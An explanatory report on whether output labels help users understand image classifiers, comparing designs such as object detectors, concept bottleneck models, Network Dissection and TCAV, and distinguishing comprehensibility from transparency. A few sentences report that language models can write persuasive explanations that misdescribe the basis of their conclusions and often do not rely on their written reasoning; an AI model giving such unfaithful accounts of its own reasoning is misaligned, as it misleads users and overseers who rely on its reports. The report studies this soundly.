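# Output Labels as Explanations: Whether They Help Users Understand a Classifier, and How Comprehensibility Differs from Transparency

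## What output labels are, and what comprehensible and transparent mean

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a set of categories, called classes. Some classifiers output more than the class. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) gives the example of a system that classifies a picture as "factory" and also lists objects it found in the picture, such as "machine", "worker" and "conveyor belt". A person who reads the list can explain the decision by reasoning that people and machines beside a conveyor belt are likely to be in a factory, but the person has to supply that reasoning because the classifier outputs only the class and the list.

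An output label, or label for short, is a word or phrase that a system outputs alongside its classification to name an object or feature of the input. For example, a system might output the label "conveyor belt" alongside the class "factory". Machine-learning researchers often use "label" for the class itself, but this report does not. A concept is a property that people have a name for, such as "grass" or "striped", and that name can serve as a label.

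Labels are of interest because a class alone tells people very little. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers through long chains of arithmetic on millions of numbers that the developers did not choose by hand. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, consider a bank that turns down a loan and tells the applicant that the algorithm's output was "no". They argue that this may be a reason for the refusal, but it explains the refusal about as well as "because I said so" explains to a child why there is no second piece of candy.

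### Four types of system

In 2016, Zachary Lipton complained that machine-learning papers used the word "interpretability" as if it were a mathematical term, although nobody had agreed on its meaning. In response, Doran and colleagues searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in computer vision, language processing, neural networks and cognitive science. They looked for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh", and then for words that appeared unusually often within a window of twenty words around them. They concluded that authors sometimes wanted to know how a system's mechanism works and at other times how a particular input had led to a particular output. Doran and colleagues call their search "shallow", and word counts are weak evidence for a conceptual division, so the types they based on it have to be justified by their usefulness.

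The starting point is the opaque system, which works like an oracle, giving answers without showing the user how inputs lead to outputs. A system can be opaque because a company licenses the software but keeps its workings secret, or because reading its code does not reveal how it gets from input to output. Besold and Uckelman, following a 2016 analysis by Burrell, add a third reason, which is that many users cannot read code. They think explanations can help when users cannot read the code or follow the mathematics, but secrecy is different because the system's owner may want it.

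An interpretable system is one where the user can see, study and understand how it mathematically turns inputs into outputs. A regression model gives each feature a weight, and a user can compare the weights to see which features matter most. A linear classifier draws a boundary between classes, and a user can check which side a case falls on. Interpretability requires both transparency and a user with some technical knowledge. Doran and colleagues doubt that most users could interpret a deep neural network, which may learn its own features and transform them many times.

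Along with its answer, a comprehensible system outputs symbols that let the user relate properties of the input to the output. These symbols are mostly words, but visualizations also count. The factory classifier is comprehensible in this sense. The definition doesn't require the user to see the mapping from input to output, so a comprehensible system can also be opaque, and Besold and Uckelman speak of a possible "communicating black box". The types are therefore better read as properties than as mutually exclusive categories.

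Doran and colleagues' examples of comprehensible models fit the definition loosely. They name t-SNE, a technique that draws data with many dimensions as a flat map, and pictures of what the units of an image network respond to. Neither is a classifier that prints words next to a class. The factory picture fits the definition much better and is the relevant example for output labels.

The last type, the "truly explainable" system, was still a proposal when they published the paper, which sketches such a system but doesn't report one that works. Interpretable and comprehensible systems, they write, "enable explanations of decisions, but do not yield explanations themselves". They consider it dangerous to leave the reasoning to the user, because two analysts who know different things about the data may explain the same decision differently. A truly explainable system would use an added reasoning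 engine to produce the line of reasoning itself, from features that people understand to the decision.

### Comprehensible to whom

Comprehensibility comes in degrees because the user has to connect the symbols. Doran and colleagues tie the degree to how easily the user can do this and make sense of them. Someone who has worked on an assembly line will immediately connect "machine", "worker" and "conveyor belt" with "factory", while someone who has never heard of a conveyor belt will get less from the same list. Some users will also accept almost any link between the objects, while others want one that holds under strict assumptions. A classifier therefore has no single degree of comprehensibility that applies to every user.

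Besold and Uckelman make the same point about explanations in general by asking why a certain car is red. One true answer is that it reflects light at wavelengths of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres. Another is that red is the owner's favourite colour. The first answer doesn't help someone who has no concept of a wavelength, and it is of little use in a conversation about the owner's taste. Besold and Uckelman argue that a reason becomes an explanation only if it is relevant to what the person wanted to know and lets them act in a more informed way. They infer that no single answer from an automated system is guaranteed to explain its decision to everyone.

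Doran and colleagues compare both kinds of system with a doctor to show why each is worth having. Most people, they suggest, think of a doctor as a black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. When talking to a patient, the doctor acts somewhat like a comprehensible system, naming the high-level indicators that the tests revealed without explaining how the tests work. With other doctors, she can act more like an interpretable system and outline the technical reasoning that led from the symptoms and results to the diagnosis, so that they can check whether the evidence supports it and whether she weighed each piece reasonably. Which kind of system is preferable depends on the user's background and purpose.

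Doran and colleagues compare a machine's explanation to a doctor's. A doctor may simplify, work with a patient's incomplete and partly mistaken ideas about the body, or leave out a worrying detail that doesn't affect the treatment. They infer that completeness might not even be desirable in a machine's explanation.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the neural network. A doctor who speaks simply to a patient can also give a technical account, and the patient trusts the doctor partly because colleagues could ask for it. A neural network that outputs labels may not provide any account beyond those labels.

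### Michie's three criteria

Doran and colleagues present the comprehensible system as an echo of an older idea. In a 1988 paper, *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years*, the artificial-intelligence researcher Donald Michie distinguished three standards that a learning program might meet. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still uses them:

- Weak: the program's predictions get better as it learns from data.
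- Strong: the program also expresses what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form.
- Ultra-strong: the program also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than a person who studied the training data alone.

Michie was working at the time on problems that defeat human experts. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), a report for a research institute of the US Army, describes studies of chess endgames. Endgames suit this work because a computer can work out every position and so provide a perfect answer key. A. J. Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar, studied the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, and tests showed that he had mastered only part of it. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted programs that could extract concepts from a database of solved positions and teach them to experts. They also wanted rules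 that both computers and people could interpret, because they thought it dangerous to automate work such as air-traffic control without such rules.

Output labels meet these standards less fully than the word "echo" suggests. Michie's strong criterion applies to the learned hypothesis, the general rule that the program took from its data, whereas a list of labels describes only one input. The labels "machine, worker, conveyor belt" describe what is in one photograph, but they don't show whether the classifier assigns "factory" to every picture with a conveyor belt, assigns it only to those that also have workers, or uses a rule that ignores conveyor belts. A decision tree, a branching series of explicit tests on the input, meets the strong criterion, but a neural network that outputs labels may not.

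The ultra-strong criterion carries over better, because it judges a system by what people can do after encountering it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* concludes that this makes explanation an empirical question, answered by testing whether people can use what is explained correctly. An explanation that looks good is poor evidence of comprehensibility, since large language models can write persuasive explanations that misdescribe the basis of their own conclusions.

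### Unsettled usage

Other authors do not keep Doran and colleagues' terms apart. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, report that Bibal and Frénay treat comprehensibility as essentially a synonym of interpretability. According to Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Guidotti and colleagues do the same. Markus and colleagues considered the distinction and decided that they did not need it "from a practical viewpoint". They reason that inaccessible inner workings limit how accurately any explanation can describe a model, and that their separate measure of accuracy already captures this loss. This simplification is reasonable for a survey, although it treats what the user can see as part of how accurate the explanation is.

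Some authors instead use "comprehensible" to mean that people can understand the learned model itself. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, apply the word to a learning algorithm that can represent what it has learned in a form that people understand. They trace the idea to Ryszard Michalski, who wanted computers to produce symbolic descriptions like those of a human expert. Fürnkranz and colleagues give a measurable definition, in which one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it by hand to new cases. Under either definition, the factory classifier's labels would not make it comprehensible, because a user who has only the labels has no model to apply.

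*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) is closer to Doran and colleagues. It calls a system comprehensible if the system can present information in a format that people understand, regardless of its inner workings. It also notes that the field still has no universally applicable definition of an explainable system.

Other work draws a similar distinction under different names, sometimes nearly reversed. *Before the Clinic* (2025), on the design of health-care systems, calls a system interpretable if a user can intuit the cause of a decision, and understandable if the user can find out how the system works. A clinician in intensive care who receives a mortality score needs interpretability to see which of the patient's characteristics drove it. Understandability covers matters such as how the system combines physiological measurements with written notes. Interpretability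 in this sense requires no deep knowledge of the algorithm, so it is closer to Doran and colleagues' "comprehensible" than to their "interpretable".

*Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (2025) instead divides opacity into two kinds, semantic and mechanistic. Semantic opacity arises because a network computes with features that don't match the concepts people think in. Mechanistic opacity concerns how the network gets from features to a decision. Output labels can reduce semantic opacity at most, and according to the paper, linking features to concepts has limited value while the decision mechanism stays opaque. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) keeps the 2017 types and applies them to research that breaks networks down into their components. In his view, such research can make a network more interpretable without making it more comprehensible.

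"Transparent" also has no settled meaning. According to a footnote in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), some authors call a system transparent if users can see part of its inner state, while others use the word for almost any information about how a system reaches decisions and what it is meant to do. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) requires an explicit and faithful connection between the algorithm and its interpretation. The word has an even broader meaning in law, and *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) finds the purely algorithmic sense too restrictive for the European Union's AI Act.

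In this report, a system is comprehensible if it outputs symbols from which a user can work out a relation between input and output, so it can be more comprehensible to one user than to another. A system is transparent, or "interpretable" in Doran and colleagues' terms, if the user can inspect and follow its mapping from input to output. It is opaque if the user cannot see or follow this mapping.

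A label or explanation is faithful if it names something that contributed to the decision. It is plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "Conveyor belt" is a plausible label for a picture of a factory because factories have conveyor belts, and it would be just as plausible if the classifier had relied only on the lighting.

Markus and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, requiring an explanation to be true to the model and to contain enough information to compute the output from the input. A short list of labels will rarely contain that much. Plausibility can be measured directly by asking people. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 participants on rules that a program had learned in four subject areas. They found no sign that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of the areas people preferred longer ones.

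## How a system produces labels alongside its classification

A separate program may have produced the label "conveyor belt" without any contact with the classifier. The classifier may instead have computed a score for "conveyor belt" and used it to arrive at "factory". The user sees the same words in both cases.

A system may use a label to compute the class, in which case changing only that label can change the class. If the system doesn't use the label this way, changing it affects only what the user reads. The label may still be faithful to the decision, because the classifier may have used the same object or feature, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

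Some systems run an object detector alongside the classifier. Others fit labels to a classifier that is already trained, compute concepts before predicting the class, or have a language model write the features as text.

### An object detector beside the classifier

The simplest design runs two programs on the same photograph. The classifier outputs a class, such as "factory". The object detector, a program that finds objects and draws a box around each, outputs names such as "machine" and "worker". The system prints both outputs together. Neither program receives the other's output, so the labels do not affect the classification.

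A single network can have the same structure. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that predict both concepts (c) and a class (y) from the same input (x), written as c ← x → y. Editing c in such a network has no effect on y. The two outputs are still related, because training the network to predict concepts shapes the features it also uses to predict the class. In a test on bird photographs, this training reduced the species classification error from 17.5% to 16.2%.

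A detector names everything that it recognizes, including objects that had nothing to do with the class. Aminimehr, Khani and colleagues (2023), in *TbExplain*, tried to keep only the relevant ones. Their system classifies scenes such as bedrooms and works as follows:

1. A ResNet, a common type of image network, assigns the class.
2. A detector called YOLOv5 draws boxes around objects and gives a confidence for each.
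3. A heat-map method marks the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the class.
4. For each object, the system works out what share of the box the heat map covers and multiplies this share by the detector's confidence. It keeps the object's name if the result exceeds a threshold, which Aminimehr and colleagues set at 0.08.
5. The system inserts the class and the remaining names into a fixed sentence.

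Suppose the detector finds a bed with a confidence of 0.9 and the heat map covers half of its box. The bed scores 0.45 and stays on the list. A lamp with a confidence of 0.5 and a tenth of its box covered scores 0.05 and drops off the list. The labels now depend on the classifier's behavior, but they still don't affect the classification, because the ResNet assigns the class before the system selects them.

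When the ResNet gives its top class a probability below 0.7, the system instead uses the detected objects to choose the class. During training, it counted how often each object appears in each type of scene. If 60 of 100 beds were in bedrooms, each bed in a new photograph adds 0.6 to the score for "bedroom", and the system chooses the class with the highest total. The labels therefore determine the class for these photographs only, and a user with the counts could check the arithmetic. If the ResNet's top probability is below 0.7 and the detector finds nothing, the system outputs the ResNet's class with a warning that it is unreliable.

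Using the objects to override ResNet's classification when its confidence was low raised accuracy from 78.34% to 82.47% on one set of nine scene types. On another set, accuracy rose from 79.11% to 80%, a difference of two photographs out of 225. Aminimehr and colleagues also checked the labels against up to three representative objects that they chose themselves in each of 108 photographs, and 65.94% matched. This figure measures whether the labels are plausible, because the comparison is with objects that people consider typical of a scene such as a bedroom. The researchers, however, take it as the share of cases in which their system correctly interprets the classifier's reasoning.

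Since then, models that accept free text have begun to replace detectors with a fixed vocabulary. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, use Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images, to propose concepts for a photograph. A second model, SAM 3, looks for each concept in the photograph, and the system discards the concepts that it can't find. A third model paints over one concept at a time, filling the gap with plausible background, and the classifier runs again on each edited photograph. A concept's contribution is the drop in the score of the original class:

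contribution = score for the original photograph − score without the concept

This method requires no access to the classifier's internals, so it also works on classifiers that companies offer only as online services. The labels still play no part in producing the classification, but each one comes with a measured effect. These effects have to be interpreted carefully. In one example involving a class of birds, the average drop was large for "parrot" and "avian" and small for "beak" and "eye". The automatically generated summary was that the classifier doesn't rely mainly on the shape of the beak and eye. But painting over the parrot removes the whole bird, so a large drop there doesn't show which of the bird's features mattered.

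### Labels fitted to a finished classifier

Researchers can also leave a classifier as it is and work out afterwards which concepts go with its outputs. This traditionally requires a probe dataset, a set of images in which people have marked the concepts.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a simple version in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used a ResNet that assigns photographs to one of 365 scene classes. They ran it on one of their probe datasets, ADE20k, which contains 19,733 images with marked objects and parts, and recorded the class it assigned to each image. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the network's class from the marked objects and parts.

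The regression gives each concept a weight for each class. To score a class, it adds a constant and the weights of the concepts that are present, and a higher score means a higher probability. It learns to predict the network's output even where the network is wrong. If the network classifies a park as a golf course, the regression's target is "golf course".

With hundreds of concepts, the formula could become very long. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. They varied the penalty to produce explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. One of their formulas for "bedroom" uses 37 concepts. A bed adds 4.2, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and sky adds 1.3, although few people would name sky as a sign of a bedroom.

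The labels in this design do not affect the classification. The network computes the class from pixels and would do so in the same way without the regression. To explain the classification of a new photograph, a person or a detector must also identify which concepts the photograph contains.

### A worked example: golf course or street

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote a short example for the participants in an experiment. It gives this formula:

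golf course = 3.71 + 2.61 grass + 1.85 sky + 1.03 person − 1.94 building − 1.75 wall − 0.87 road

Each concept counts as 1 if present in the photograph and 0 if absent. A photograph with grass and sky but none of the other concepts scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17.

Another photograph shows a building, sky, a person and a road, but no grass or wall. Its score for "golf course" is:

| Term | Weight | Present? | Amount added |
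|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2.61 | No | 0 |
| Building | −1.94 | Yes | −1.94 |
| Sky | 1.85 | Yes | 1.85 |
| Wall | −1.75 | No | 0 |
| Person | 1.03 | Yes | 1.03 |
| Road | −0.87 | Yes | −0.87 |
| Constant | 3.71 | Always | 3.71 |
| **Total** | | | **3.78** |

The formula for "street" has its own weights and constant. For the same photograph it gives 2.11 + 2.06 + 1.50 − 0.88 + 1.04 = 5.83. Since 5.83 is higher than 3.78, the explanation predicts that the network will output "street". The network computes its output from the pixels, so its actual output can differ from this prediction.

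A system that outputs only labels would reduce all this to "street: building, sky, person, road". The list leaves out the weights, so a reader will probably take all four objects as reasons for "street", even though one has a weight of −0.88 and counted against it. The list also doesn't show that the sky and the person raised the score for "golf course".

The list also leaves out concepts that are absent. If the photograph had contained grass, its score for "golf course" would have been 3.78 + 2.61 = 6.39. That is higher than the 5.83 for "street", unless grass also adds at least 0.56 to the "street" score. The absence of grass may therefore have determined the classification, but a list of detected objects can't show this.

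Finally, the list leaves out the constant, which no label can convey because it corresponds to no object. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the constant as balancing the scores between classes. Without the constants, the photograph would score 0.07 for "golf course" and 4.79 for "street", a much wider gap. A photograph with none of the concepts in either formula would score 3.71 for "golf course" and 1.04 for "street", so the explanation would predict "golf course" from the constants alone.

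*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes interpretable basis decomposition, a related method from Zhou and colleagues (2018) that starts from the network's own weights. In its last step, an image network typically multiplies a list of internal numbers by a list of weights for each class. The method approximates each class's weights as a sum of a few concept directions. Each direction is a pattern in the internal numbers that goes with a concept such as "bed". This ties the explanation more closely to the network than a regression on its outputs does, but the concepts rarely reproduce the weights exactly, and the method leaves the rest unnamed.

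### Naming neurons with Network Dissection

Other methods look for concepts inside the network. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) name individual neurons, the small units whose outputs a network combines to reach a class. Each neuron in the layers they study produces an activation map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds to each part of an image. For example, a neuron in a network that classifies places might respond mainly to table lamps.

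Their probe dataset, Broden, combines several collections of images in which people have marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, often down to the pixel. The method names a neuron in four steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, and mark the image regions above it.
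3. Compare these regions with the regions that people marked for each of 1,197 concepts. The score for a concept is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers, added up over the dataset.
4. Name the neuron after the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

A score of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the threshold and notes that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues had already argued that a different threshold changes how many neurons get names but leaves the ranking of networks stable. That supports their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that a particular neuron's name is right.

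To test the names, raters looked at the image patches to which a neuron responded most strongly and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last layer tested, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had few suitable names for simple colors and textures. These percentages cover only neurons for which raters had already agreed with a human description, so they leave out the neurons hardest to name.

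A system could label a photograph by listing the names of the neurons that respond strongly to it. The network uses those neurons' activations to compute the class, but it doesn't use their names, so renaming a neuron called "lamp" wouldn't change the class. According to the 2023 critique, the method also doesn't reveal what role a neuron plays in the prediction, or whether removing it would matter.

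Bau and colleagues also showed that a network can classify equally well when its neurons match fewer concepts that people can name. They mixed the outputs of 256 neurons and adjusted the next step to undo the mixing. The altered network gave exactly the same answers, but the number of different concepts the method found fell by 80%.

The method long worked only for concepts already annotated in images. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user supply any list of concepts and use a segmentation model to mark which concept each pixel shows. Their method builds on earlier work that names neurons with logical formulas, such as "(Cat AND White) OR Dog" for a neuron that responds to white cats and to dogs. On 512 neurons of a scene classifier, machine-marked images worked about as well as human-annotated ones. For the strongest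 activations, the average overlap was 0.079 with machine marking and 0.070 with human marking. Both are low, so machine marking saves annotation work more than it improves the fit between neurons and names.

### Measuring a concept's influence with TCAV

Network Dissection identifies what a neuron responds to. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how a concept affects the score for a class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates TCAV with the concept "striped" and the class "zebra".

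The user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Some of Kim and colleagues' experiments used only 30 photographs from a search engine. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one of its layers. These activations place each photograph at a point in a space with one dimension per neuron in the layer. A simple classifier then finds a flat boundary between the striped and the random photographs. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

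The next step takes photographs of zebras and asks what would happen to the "zebra" score if the activations moved very slightly in the striped direction. In mathematical terms this is a directional derivative:

S = ∇h · v

Here h is the score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations, ∇h is the rate at which the score changes with each activation, and v is the "striped" vector. If S is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S were positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score would be 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the direction of each effect, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one.

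Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In the networks they tested, stripes mattered for "zebra" and red for "fire engine".

The vector stands for whatever the example photographs have in common, which may differ from what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues built a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three most similar pictures all showed pinstripes. They suggest the reason may be the ties or suits a CEO may wear.

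The measurement uses the network's actual computation, so it is closer to the decision than a regression that uses only the outputs. But the user chose the word "striped", and the network never uses it to compute a class. TCAV also describes a whole class, so it doesn't produce a list of labels for one photograph. And as Yeh and colleagues point out, a concept may be related to the class even if the most important concept hasn't been found.

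### Naming concepts without marked images

Recent methods for classifiers that are already trained take their vocabulary from language models. Many also use CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in the same numerical form, so a program can calculate how well a phrase fits an image. These methods can translate a classifier's internal numbers into CLIP's and look for the nearest phrases.

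Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, argue that earlier methods also translated features that mattered little to the classification. One such method gave the label "cushions" for a photograph that the classifier had called "cat", because the cushions took up much of the picture. Their method, TEXTER, identifies the few neurons that contributed most to the class. It then generates an artificial image that strongly activates these neurons and finds the phrases that best fit that image. For the cat photograph, TEXTER gave "whisker spots".

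The labels come from a list of 130 candidate phrases. A language model generates 100 of them from the name of the predicted class, and a model given the photograph generates the other 30. Most of the candidates for "cat" are therefore things people associate with cats, so the system is likely to produce a plausible label even when the classifier relied on something else.

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, use a language model to propose concepts for each class and CLIP to map where each concept appears in the image. Their method then looks for a pattern of activations to go with each map, so that the maps and patterns together reproduce the network's activations as closely as possible. Methods of this type usually find the maps and patterns at the same time, which leaves a person to guess what each one means. Here the maps are fixed in advance,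 so every pattern has a name. The classifier is unchanged and does not use the labels to reach its classification.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model puts the labels on the path by computing the class from them. Koh and colleagues describe it with two functions:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The function g takes the input x, such as a photograph, and outputs a score for each concept. The function f takes these scores and outputs the class y. In a factory classifier, g might output scores for "machine", "worker" and "conveyor belt", and f would compute the class from those scores alone. If a system used the formula for "golf course" in this way, the formula would be part of the computation from x to y.

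Koh and colleagues trace the idea to 2009, when Kumar and colleagues used it for faces and Lampert and colleagues for animals. Neural networks that went straight from image to class soon became more accurate, and researchers largely set the idea aside. Koh and colleagues revived it in 2020 by turning an ordinary network into a bottleneck model. The developer resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept, then trains each neuron to match its concept.

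Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train such a model:

- Independent: train g to predict concepts from images, and separately train f to predict the class from the correct concepts.
- Sequential: train g first, then train f on the concept scores that g outputs, mistakes included.
- Joint: train both together to minimize the error on the class plus λ times the error on the concepts. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter.

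They tested the models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing color as concepts, and on knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models were about as accurate as a standard network or slightly better. On the birds, the standard network misidentified 17.5% of photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. Joint training loses less accuracy because it lets the network adjust each concept to suit the classification, but an adjusted concept may no longer fit its name.

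The main benefit is that a user can edit the concepts. If a radiologist sees that the model has labeled an artifact as a bone spur, she can correct that value, and f computes a new grade for the severity of the arthritis. This works only if the class depends on the concepts alone. Some models also pass the image to the final step. Koh and colleagues note that this creates a side channel, so a user can no longer isolate the effect of changing one concept.

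Even when the classification is computed from the labels, a label can misdescribe the photograph. The annotations of the birds contained many errors, so Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes. If more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave that label to all crows. A model that learns from such data may output "black wings" for a crow whose wings aren't visible. With a bottleneck, the user also sees only part of the computation. For the birds, f is a single layer with one weight for each pair of concept and class, much like the golf-course formula, but g is a large neural network.

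Later systems extend this design to objects and regions. In *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding* (2022), a network estimates the probability that a photograph contains certain groups of objects, and a logistic regression predicts the scene from these probabilities. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives the group's influence, which the system can report and a bare list of labels omits. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) adds a detector. The system cuts out the regions that match named concepts, computes concept scores for each region, and combines the regions to predict a class.

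Other recent work reduces the need for concept annotations. Yamauchi and colleagues report that some newer bottleneck models use CLIP to annotate the training images, and others add concepts proposed by a language model. *CFM* (2026) describes a general-purpose vision model that splits its output into contributions from named concepts. The model multiplies each concept's strength by the concept's similarity to the text of the answer.

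### Language models that write the features as text

A language model that accepts images can take a photograph and a written instruction and reply in text with a class and a list of the photograph's features. Developers need no detector, probe dataset or special training for this.

Before such models were common, researchers trained networks to write explanations by giving them human-written examples. Yamauchi and colleagues object that these networks often reproduce the annotators' habits and fail to reveal what drove the classification.

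*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer approach with four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. Each prompt contained one or five example photographs for each of two to four classes, followed by a new photograph to classify. In one condition the model gave only the class. In another it also listed, in short noun phrases, the smallest set of visible features that would support the class, which is very close to the factory example. In other conditions it had to give a one-sentence explanation, if–then rules, or statements in a formal logic.

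Whether the written features contribute to the classification depends partly on their order. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so features written after the class can't have influenced it. Features written first can influence the class, but the model still has access to the photograph, which is the side channel that Koh and colleagues warn about, and it may not use its own list. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite earlier findings that models often don't rely on the reasoning they have written.

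Asking a language model for an explanation can also change its classification. Accuracy was 93.8% when the models gave only the class and 90.1% when they had to write formal logic, or about 15 more errors in 416 trials. The difference is small, but methods that explain a finished classifier from the outside can't cause it, because the classifier has already given its answer.

A language model may also just describe the photograph while another program classifies it. Russo and colleagues use Gemma 3 this way. The model then serves as an object detector with a larger vocabulary, and the other program does not use its labels to classify the photograph.

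### The designs compared

The table lists the methods for finished classifiers separately, because they produce different kinds of output.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Are the labels on the path? | Dates and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector beside the classifier | The photograph, to both programs | A class and a list of objects | No, unless the system also uses the objects to choose the class | 2023: Aminimehr and colleagues; 2026, with free text: Russo and colleagues |
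| Regression fitted afterwards | Marked concepts in a probe dataset and the classifier's outputs | A weighted formula for each class | No | 2022: Ramaswamy and colleagues |
| Network Dissection | Images with marked regions and the neurons' activations | A name for each neuron | The neurons are, but their names are not | 2017: Bau and colleagues; 2025, with machine-marked images: La Rosa and Gilpin |
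| TCAV | Example photographs of a concept, photographs of a class and the network's activations | The share of the class's photographs for which the concept raises the score | No, but the measurement runs through the network | 2017: Kim and colleagues |
| Phrases matched to a finished classifier | The network's activations and candidate phrases from a language model | Phrases for a photograph or a class | No | 2025: Yamauchi and colleagues; 2026: Akash and colleagues |
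| Concept bottleneck model | The photograph | Concept scores, then a class computed from them | Yes | 2020: Koh and colleagues; 2025, with image regions: *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* |
| Language model that writes features | The photograph and an instruction | A class and features as text | Possibly, if the features come before the class | 2026: Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues |

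## Why a system can be comprehensible without being transparent

In most of the designs above, the classifier computes the class without using the labels, but the labels can still make sense to the user. The argument that a system can be comprehensible while its workings stay hidden has four steps:

1. The labels describe the input. "Machine, worker, conveyor belt" is correct if the photograph shows a machine, a worker and a conveyor belt.
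2. The user supplies the link from the labels to the class by drawing on what they know about factories.
3. Neither the labels' correctness nor the user's knowledge of factories depends on how the classifier arrived at "factory".
4. The user can therefore reach a satisfying account of the decision that describes something the classifier never did.

This argument shows that the user's account can be wrong about the classifier, but not that it usually is.

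Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers any other information the model can provide. He points out that people routinely accept post-hoc explanations from one another. A person can give reasons for a decision even though nobody can follow how their brain works, and the process that produces the reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision. In one of his examples, which is close to output labels, researchers use an image classifier's internal representations to train a second model that writes captions. Lipton suggests that people might regard the captions as interpretations of the classifications. He warns that a model trained to imitate human explanations may produce plausible text that misdescribes the decisions it is supposed to explain.

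### A constructed example: machinery or watermark

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, sort the same collection of photographs. A outputs "factory" when a photograph shows machinery, while B does so when there is a certain picture agency's watermark in the corner. Both systems also run the same object detector, so they output the same object labels for every photograph.

The collection contains 100 photographs of factories. All show machinery, which the detector finds, and 95 have the watermark. No other photograph in the collection has it. A user reads labels such as "machine, worker, conveyor belt" and predicts "factory" for all 100. The user then does the same for 100 new factory photographs from a source that doesn't use the watermark.

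| Photographs | User predicts "factory" | A outputs "factory" | B outputs "factory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 factories from the collection | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 100 factories without the watermark | 100 | 100 | 0 |

On the original collection, the user's predictions match A on all 100 photographs and B on 95, so the user seems to understand B well. On the new photographs, the predictions match A on 100 and B on none. The user believed throughout that both classifiers recognize factories by their machinery, which was true of A but never of B.

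Studying the labels more closely wouldn't help, because both systems give the same labels. The five photographs that B gets wrong are only a weak clue. A user who checks ten of the original 100 at random has a 58% chance of missing all five, and a user who finds one may dismiss it as an ordinary mistake.

To tell A from B, someone has to change one thing in a photograph and leave the rest alone. In a watermarked photograph, painting over the machinery changes only A's output, while painting over the watermark changes only B's. Adding the watermark to a picture of a beach makes B output "factory". Someone relying on the labels would think to test only the machinery, because the detector has no label for a watermark. That test would show that B doesn't need the machinery, but not what B uses instead. Someone who could read B's rule would immediately see that it uses the watermark.

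*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a similar problem in criminal justice. Some American courts use programs that predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. Most of these programs use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a second program could reproduce many of the predictions from race. It would then explain those predictions by race, which the original program had not used.

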